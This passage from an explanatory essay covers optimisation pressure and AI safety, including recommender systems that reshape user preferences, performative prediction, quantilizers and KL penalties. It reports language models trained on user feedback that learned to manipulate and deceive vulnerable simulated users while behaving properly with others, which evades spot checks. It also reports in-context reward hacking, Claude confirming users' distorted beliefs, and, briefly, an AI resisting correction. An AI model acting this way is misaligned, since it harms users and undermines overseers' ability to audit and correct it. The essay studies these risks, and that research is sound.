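AlphaZero's neural network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to some weighted combination of these numbers. They searched for combinations that used as few of the numbers as possible and were linked to AlphaZero's plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if a second AI could learn it and use it to choose moves. Then they found chess positions that illustrated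 each concept.

In one of these positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue playing on the king's side. AlphaZero moves its queen to c1, preparing to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues showed positions like this to four top grandmasters, including former world champions. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of its choices, and their comments suggested they understood the plans. The ideas often combined familiar concepts in ways that went against traditional chess principles.

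So some of AlphaZero's knowledge was opaque only until somebody found a way to teach it. The study does not show how much of the rest is teachable, because Schut and colleagues had discarded every concept that the second AI could not learn, and people would probably have found those the hardest. The students were also exceptionally good, and an idea that only a handful of people can learn remains opaque to nearly everyone it might affect.

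### Understanding proofs found by AI

In October 2026, researchers published an AI's solution to problems that had defeated experts for decades. One of them, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes roughly n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that lowers it to 1.9992, and another that lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

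An internal Anthropic model discovered the central algorithm while it was supposed to be working on a cryptography problem. The model produced 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) without any human input, far more than most people would want to read. Yet Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the algorithm, simplified it, strengthened it and found new uses for it. They replaced one part with known methods. The algorithm built on work from the early 1980s, and they had already tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

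Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, soon simplified the argument further, with help from AI agents, although their version gives a smaller speed-up. It is based on an identity that anyone who remembers school algebra can check. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, whatever the values of x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃,

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃),

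where the sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3.

The right-hand side uses seven multiplications to do the work of two, but many different calculations can share the six products inside the sum. This is possible because the x's and y's can be anything, so the algorithm chooses values that allow the sharing. If 600 calculations share each product, the shared products add only 6/600 = 0.01 multiplications per calculation. Including the one product that cannot be shared, each calculation needs 1.01 multiplications instead of 2. The algorithm applies the trick repeatedly, which multiplies the savings.

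Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*) estimate that the original explanation of the central routine took about 18 pages and that Karingula and Lovett cut this to 7. Chan and colleagues then found a different solution to 3SUM that takes about 5 pages in total. Their approach also answered a question that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open, by giving faster ways to find five numbers that add up to zero, and to do the same with seven numbers or any larger odd count. All of this happened within about six weeks of the original announcement.

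A computer-checked proof does not provide this kind of understanding. A proof assistant such as Lean can establish that a theorem is true by checking that every step follows from earlier ones, even if nobody understands the argument. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper, Anthropic used an AI to check the paper's main results in Lean and published the code.

Chan and colleagues mention an AI-generated solution to 3SUM that had passed Lean's checks but had no human-written explanation. They could say only that it appeared to use the same basic operation as their own solution. Other researchers can safely rely on such a result, but they can't easily tell whether its method would also work for five numbers instead of three.

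The 3SUM case may be unusually encouraging. The problem was famous, so several expert teams had a reason to study the solution immediately, and a short explanation happened to exist. Most machine-generated results will attract much less attention.

### Opaque for now or opaque in principle

A result is opaque for now if a manageable explanation exists but nobody has found it. The digits of pi show how well hidden such an explanation can be. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) points out that statistical compression methods cannot recognise the mathematical content of pi, even though any finite run of its digits from the start is highly compressible.

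 A short program can generate as many of those digits as anyone wants.

A result is opaque in principle if it has no explanation much simpler than itself. A counting argument shows that nearly all strings of digits are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ possible descriptions that are at least 20 digits shorter. So fewer than one string in 500,000 has such a description, and the rest have no description much shorter than the string itself.

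Optimised results are not typical strings, however, and even one with a short description can be hard to understand. The 32 cells that mattered in Thompson's circuit have 18 bits of settings each, which makes 576 bits, or 72 bytes, about as much as a short sentence. People can read all of them and still not see how the circuit measures time. A full explanation would have to follow the electrical interactions between all the circuit's parts at once, and there may be no simpler one.

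People who fail to find a simple explanation for a result can't conclude that none exists, because mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest description of every string. If someone does find a good explanation, it shows that the result was only temporarily opaque.

Even results that people could understand may remain opaque if AI systems produce them faster than experts can study them. If AI produces 100 important results a month and experts can work through only 10, the backlog grows by 90 every month. People would then have to leave most of the results unused or rely on ones they had tested but did not understand.

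## How an optimiser gradually changes people and institutions

Thompson's search could raise its score only by changing the circuit, because the two tones stayed the same. A recommender system, which chooses what to show each user, can also change the users whose clicks determine its score. In the earlier examples of Goodhart's law, the true goal stayed fixed while the proxy stopped tracking it. But a system that changes people can shift what they want towards what it offers, and they may then truthfully say that they are satisfied.

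### Serving people or changing them

Suppose a news app shows a reader one article today and one tomorrow, and its score is the expected number of clicks. She clicks on factual reports 50% of the time and on angry opinion pieces 45% of the time. A report doesn't change her tastes, but an opinion piece makes her angrier. She would then click on another opinion piece 65% of the time the next day, and on a report only 40% of the time.

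| Today, then tomorrow | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her tastes had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Report, report | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Report, opinion | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Opinion, report | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Opinion, opinion | 0.45 + 0.65 = 1.10 | 0.90 |

A system that maximises only the next click shows her a report on both days, while one that maximises total clicks over both days shows her two opinion pieces. The opinion pieces score 10% higher, although by her original tastes they are 10% worse. This can happen even if the system gives tomorrow's clicks much less weight than today's. If tomorrow's clicks count w times as much, the opinion pieces score higher when 0.45 + 0.65w is greater than 0.50 + 0.50w, which is true for any w above one third. Nobody has to program the system to manipulate her, because her reactions are part of the environment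 it learns from.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so it has a net gain from the third step. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. If the system would gain more points per step in the long run after the change, it will always score higher by changing the person, provided it plans far enough ahead, because the loss happens only once while the gains keep adding up.

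A short horizon removes this reason to change people, but it creates other problems. A system with a short horizon keeps recommending clickbait because it gets more clicks today, even though it makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A longer horizon avoids this, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, according to Carroll and colleagues.

### Predictions that change what they predict

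Even a system that only makes forecasts can change people if somebody acts on its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the data that the world produces when people act on that model's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution:

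- A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces.
- A model θ is *performatively optimal* if its average error on D(θ) is at least as low as any other model's average error on the data which that other model would produce.

The first definition holds the data fixed while comparing models. The second takes into account that a different model would lead to different data.

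Their simplest mathematical example, a biased coin, can be adapted to the bank. Suppose that at equal interest rates, 60% of one group of borrowers would default and 40% of another. The bank charges a group more interest when it forecasts more defaults. Each percentage point of forecast above 50% raises the group's default rate by 0.3 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.3 points. The bank starts with a forecast of 60% for the first group, which would be correct at equal interest rates. The higher interest raises defaults to 63%, so the bank retrains its model and forecasts 63%, which raises defaults to 63.9%. The forecast and the default rate eventually settle at 64.3%, the stable point.

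The optimal forecast is 75%, at which 67.5% of the group default. That forecast is 7.5 points too high, but its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 at the stable point, because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. For the other group, the same model would forecast 25% and lower the default rate to 32.5%. A model that minimised its error while fully accounting for the effects of its forecasts would therefore exaggerate the difference between the groups and push them further apart.

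"Optimal" here means only that the error is smallest, and the first group would be better off at the stable point. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the error at a stable point can be arbitrarily larger than the error at the optimum.

Retraining does not always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if, among other conditions, a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model produces cannot refute it. The bank forecasts 64.3%, observes 64.3%, and sees no sign that it caused some of the defaults.

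Routine retraining alone takes the bank from 60% to 64.3%. Reaching 75% requires searching over models and taking each one's effects into account.

### When training finds the shortcut

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by acquiring more predictable users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a system to acquire more predictable users. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

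In one test, a program played repeated rounds of a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current-round score, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner's objective still covered only the current round, but the selection process favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

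A different method, Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, sometimes failed without such selection. In three of five runs, the program cooperated about 80–90% of the time, apparently because it usually repeated its last move, so cooperating seemed to go with high rewards. Developers therefore cannot assume that setting a system's planning horizon to one step will make it act short-sightedly.

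Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. They designed it so that articles changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service, so the experiment could show only whether the training method increased the change. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also shifted readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers faster, usually until only one type was left. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may seem safe because they have not found the shortcut. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple game but not in the recommender.

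In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a learning program 30 chances to recommend a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article to each of five types of simulated user. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on studies of social media, that articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, up to a maximum click rate of 75%.

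With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing ones. Suppose seven right-wing articles are enough to raise a strongly left-wing user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. The program loses about 2 clicks while showing the right-wing articles, then gains more than 5 over the next 15 left-wing ones. The program used this kind of strategy on every type of user except the centrist.

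Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it has learned to make some recommendation that it would not have learned if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The definition is useful because nobody has to decide whether the program intended to manipulate people. But they admit that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified, and this strategy would fail if opposing articles made people more moderate.

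Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the harm to simulated users. They scored each recommender's choices by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The last was a rough substitute for how people's preferences would change without a recommender.

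| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, also trained on the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that made their choices less random. Anyone who looked only at engagement would have chosen it, though it scored worst on both other measures. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which changing users' preferences increased engagement, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders do this.

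### Language models and their users

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a ranking of articles can, because it can flatter them, argue with them and remember what they said earlier. It can also drift into harmful behaviour while people are using it, without any further training. Pan and colleagues (2024) describe one form of this, in-context reward hacking, in which a model pursues an objective through repeated feedback and causes harmful side effects. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting a post to get more replies might make each version more inflammatory than the last.

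In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to reward language models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, a company that checked the conversations of 20 randomly chosen users would have about a two-in-three chance of including no vulnerable users.

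The best recent evidence about real users comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to adopt false beliefs or let the AI make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next.

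Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential to distort someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%). Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. One summary of these conversations includes the phrase "it wasn't me". These figures may be too low, since people who regret a decision may not tell the chatbot. They could also be too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors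 would make up about two thirds of a 0.076% rate. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is not precise enough to rule this out.

Users typically brought the distorted beliefs to the conversation. They looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. This loop resembles the one in which the bank's forecasts help cause the defaults that seem to confirm them, but it can happen within a single conversation.

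Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but they gave clearly worse ratings when they had acted against their own values. Ratings may therefore discourage harm that users notice and reward harm that they don't.

Training on people's preferences does not necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this by applying best-of-n selection to 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. They scored the answers with a standard preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers. Williams and Carroll's models, by contrast, learned from the feedback of simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate.

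In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the trend is hard to interpret. The rise was partly due to people discussing personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New models, a change in who gives ratings, or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot may also have contributed.

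### Beliefs that come back as evidence

When developers train a model on its users' opinions, those users may later hear their own opinions from the model and treat them as independent confirmation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user repeatedly takes noisy measurements, tells the AI what they believe, and hears its combined estimate. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. If every user starts with confidence q, the AI's combined confidence is (N − 1)λ₁q. Each user then adds λ₂ times that amount to their own confidence. Every round trip therefore multiplies the original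 confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If the result is below 1, old opinions fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, confidence in old opinions grows more than a hundredfold in 50 round trips, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

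The size of the group matters so much because the AI adds up its users' confidence as if each user were an independent witness. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and beliefs would lock in only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning that users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and knowledge from sources other than users could also break the loop.

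They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a controversial question. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions. On all four questions they tried, the group converged close to one extreme or the other. The copies received no new evidence from outside the loop, so the experiment shows what the loop can do when nothing counteracts it.

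The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT models to see whether the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages changed. Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as early-stage. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so a change in what people write after an update does not prove that the model was repeating their own beliefs back to them.

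### From individuals to institutions

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined a similar process across a whole society. In his scenario, AI makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure, such as profits, lower reported crime or customer satisfaction. At first this mostly improves life. Over time, companies rely more on manipulating customers and influencing regulators, and the police lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. The measures continue to look good, so there is no obvious moment to intervene, and people gradually lose the ability to work out what is wrong and correct it.

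In Christiano's story, society goes wrong because its institutions pursue measurable proxies. Kulveit and colleagues give another reason institutions might stop serving people, even if each AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people to function, and that AI could remove this need.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend their wages on things people want. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, about 60% of US output went to labour, and consumers accounted for about 70% of spending. A company that kept people in charge of decisions that AI made faster and better would lose business to competitors.

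People could lose influence while getting richer. If human income doubled while AI-run businesses that mostly buy from each other grew to eight times the size of today's economy, people would control only a fifth of the spending. Later, they might be unable to compete with AI businesses for land and energy.

Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to disappear along with their communities. This natural safeguard would not apply to ideas that AI systems create and pass on, because those ideas would not need healthy human communities to survive. An early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models can now easily imitate it.

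A state depends on its citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to countries that live on oil revenues, where governments tend to be less responsive to citizens because they need their citizens less. Automated police and surveillance could also make protest less effective.

These systems may not correct each other. If AI took most jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on their work, so they would lose political power. Companies that profit from AI could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

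Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual disempowerment could contribute. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams that win are the ones whose human members let the AI make value judgements for them, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

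### Resistance, small effects and missing optimisers

Real people are less passive than the simulated users in these experiments. They get bored, compare sources, change their settings and stop using services they dislike. Societies also adapt, and have slowly become more aware of the dangers of spam and social-media addiction. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny this, but fear that AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them.

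Users leaving a service does not always correct it, either. Suppose 60 of an app's 100 users click on half of the recommendations they see, and the other 40 click on a tenth. The average click rate is 34%. If the 40 dissatisfied users leave, it rises to 50%, although the recommendations have not improved. A company that tracked total clicks would notice the loss, because clicks would fall from 34 to 30 for each round of one recommendation per user. A system trained only to raise the average would be rewarded for the higher rate.

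Research on real recommenders gives only limited support to the more alarming simulations. Some randomised trials have found that recommendations can reinforce or polarise opinions, but other studies have found no such effect, and Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews have not reached a clear conclusion. Small average effects can hide large effects on a few people. If 2% of users moved 50 points on a 100-point scale of political opinion and nobody else changed, the average would move by one point. Williams and Carroll's models produced this kind of pattern by targeting vulnerable users. But a small average effect may also mean that the influence is weak, and we can't tell from experiments with simulated users which explanation is right.

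Another objection is that slow social change does not need an optimiser. Printing and television transformed societies without a machine planning the result, and competition between companies could have the effects that Kulveit and colleagues fear even if no AI wanted power. They agree, and stress that the process does not require AI systems to scheme or coordinate. Their scenario is therefore weak evidence that a single unbounded optimiser would gradually steer society. It is better understood as a warning that many limited systems could together have a similar effect, and that making each one obey its owner would then not be enough to prevent it.

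### When a change is harm and when it is learning

The figures for the news app could equally describe good influence. If the reports were pop songs and the opinion pieces were jazz, the figures would describe a listener who at first likes jazz slightly less than pop but, after hearing some, enjoys it more than she ever enjoyed pop. Most people would call that an education. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story could be changed to make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. A system therefore cannot distinguish harm from learning from the rewards alone.

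They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count when a person changes, and find problems with all of them. Judging each moment by the preferences Bob has at the time gives the system a reason to convert him. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because the system then doesn't have to wait for the benefits to outweigh his initial dislike. Using final preferences resembles the common practice of asking people to rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, which can reward an answer for being persuasive.

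Using only people's initial preferences can trap them, even though it seems safer. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's original wishes might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question. This approach also does not stop the AI from influencing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants to be a poet more than he wants to be happy, and he will hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial wishes pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

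The most cautious of the eight rules permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would consider the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. The rule would allow a tutor to teach a willing student who is later glad to have learned, but it would forbid converting Bob, because the original Bob objects. When the versions disagree strongly, the rule may forbid all influence.

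Sharma and colleagues put more weight on how people form their beliefs and values. They say an AI disempowers someone if it leads them to believe falsehoods, to make value judgements that are not really their own, or to act against their values. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they use GPS can still see the world accurately and go where they want. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues would not want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

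This helps with clear cases, but people's values are not always easy to identify. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. If she has decided on reflection that she was being too strict, the assistant should probably respect her decision. But if the assistant has been soothing her worries about her health because that earned better ratings than nagging her about vegetables, her request is poor evidence of what she wants. Her words would be the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to consider whether it had influenced her change of mind.

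## What changes when optimisation is limited

If unbounded pursuit of an objective causes the four outcomes, limiting the pursuit should weaken them. If a limit doesn't weaken one of them, that outcome probably has another cause.

### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base might be the actions a person would take in the same position. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A maximiser might crash the market, but a quantilizer probably would not, because people trying to make money rarely do.

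Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base. Picking from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of the actions in that fraction by at most 1/q and rules out the rest, so the quantilizer's probabilities satisfy

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If we multiply both sides by the harm each action does and sum over all actions, we find that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base. This limit holds however badly the designers chose the objective. With q = 0.01 and a base accident rate of 1 in 100,000, the quantilizer's accident rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and it reaches that rate only if every action that causes an accident ranks in the top 1%.

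Taylor also proved that any method with higher expected utility must make some action more than 1/q times as likely. Similarly, best-of-n selection makes no answer more than n times as likely.

The random choice is essential to quantilization. *When to use quantilization* considers agents that instead add a bonus for normal behaviour to the reward and take the action with the highest total. These agents tend to settle on one action, and if it has a hidden flaw, the flaw recurs every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected every apple.

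### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on how safe the base is. If 1 in 50 actions in the base causes an accident, the ceiling on the probability of an accident for q = 0.01 is 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human writing as the base, but such a model might imitate someone who only claims to be good, or a deceptive AI posing as a helpful expert.

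The ceiling also applies to only one decision at a time. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 per decision, an agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one accident, compared with 1% for the base. The increase in risk is larger when harm requires a combination of actions. Suppose two steps are dangerous only together, and people take each one independently 1 time in 1,000, so they take both one time in a million. If both steps rank in the top 1%, the quantilizer may take each one 10% of the time and both 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as people do. An agent could avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but it would then benefit from only one selection.

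Quantilizing can also do more harm than imitating the base when some actions have large benefits that the objective leaves out. Suppose 99% of actions in the base do 1 unit of hidden harm and the other 1% do 99 units of hidden good. The base does no net harm on average, but a quantilizer that happens to exclude the good actions does harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits are limited and hidden harms are not. If only the harms are limited, either full optimisation or imitation of the base gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

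Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and the fully optimised agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better on the true goal than full optimisers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the pinball game, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. One reason may be a shortage of data, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four.

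The limit on how much harm a quantilizer can do also limits how much it can achieve. If one in a billion human plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing such a plan. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful. Strong optimisation also takes a lot of computation with the simplest method, which draws about 1/q samples to find one in the top fraction q. Finding one in the top millionth therefore takes about a million samples. One of the researchers behind Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs regards how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

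### KL penalties and rare jackpots

Developers of language models often use a KL penalty, which penalises a model for diverging from the base model. KL divergence averages the change over all the answers the model gives, so a huge change in the probability of a very rare answer may add almost nothing to the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

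For example, suppose a model gives answers with a reward of at least t in a fraction 10/t of cases, and otherwise behaves like the base. This raises the average reward by roughly 10 points or more. The cost depends on how rare such answers are in the base:

| Reward t | How often the model gets it | KL cost if the base chance is 1/t² | KL cost if the base chance is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
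| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the enormous rewards are errors in the proxy, the model in the table is no more useful than the base. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not produce such rewards as often as this model does. When the base's chance of a reward of t or more is 1/t², the base produces a reward of 1,000 or more one time in a million. The quantilizer could do so at most 100 times as often, or one time in 10,000, while the model does so one time in 100.

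Results are much better when the errors have light tails, such as those in the last column. If the errors are also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that gradually weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for word sequences that the larger model would rate unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

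This is somewhat reassuring, but they could search only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and they admit that errors are probably not independent of true utility. More recently, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reported that an attack on a reward model was enough to produce heavy tails. Under a KL penalty, the target reward kept rising while a separate gold score rose and then fell. The gold score was much steadier with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to the answers whose probability has grown most. The most extreme measure in that family counts only the largest increase, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits.

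Kwa and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would find the near-zero-divergence models in their theorem. They are more worried about developers holding the divergence at a fixed level, because a model could then keep raising its reward by exploiting worse errors at the expense of quality. Capping each reward would prevent this, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would be penalised no more for ruin than for a large loss.

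### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold. If it only had to be 95% sure of having made 32 paperclips, it could stop once it was that sure, while Bostrom's maximiser would keep counting. But it could also build a maximiser to make the paperclips, since that would meet the threshold too. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing the job to a maximiser is rare in its base distribution of actions.

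A reader of *When to use quantilization* illustrates the appeal of a threshold with teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If higher scores always bring more pay, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. But if pay depends only on reaching a certain mark, good teachers who care about real learning can reach it without teaching to the test, although bad teachers will still be tempted. The mark has to be modest because, as with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law errors, continually raising it can be no better than having no mark.

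### Protecting what the proxy leaves out

Another approach is to penalise side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 that an AI should lose utility if the world becomes very different from how it would have been without the AI. In the simplest version, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the AI must not change any attribute that its proxy leaves out. Any rise in the proxy then also raises true utility.

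This rule can keep true utility below its maximum. In the recommender example, the feed starts with revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget of 100. If diversity and well-being must stay at 7, revenue and engagement can't both rise, and true utility stays at 16. If the feed had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with budget to spare, the same rule would have allowed it to reach (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

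Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. People choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of budget, let the AI raise them for a while, and then choose again. At (1, 1, 7, 7), people should choose revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four attributes add the same utility per unit of budget, so people should stop the AI there.

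They prove that this improves matters if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. If the AI could waste resources, it could sacrifice a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. People must also be able to change the proxy, so the method would fail if the AI resisted correction.

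In theory, combining the two remedies works even better. At each stage, the proxy covers the most and least worthwhile attributes, and the AI keeps the others fixed. The feed could trade diversity for revenue to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and then trade well-being for engagement to reach (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. But at every stage, people would have to know what each attribute is worth, even one as hard to measure as well-being.

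### Setting a limit in advance

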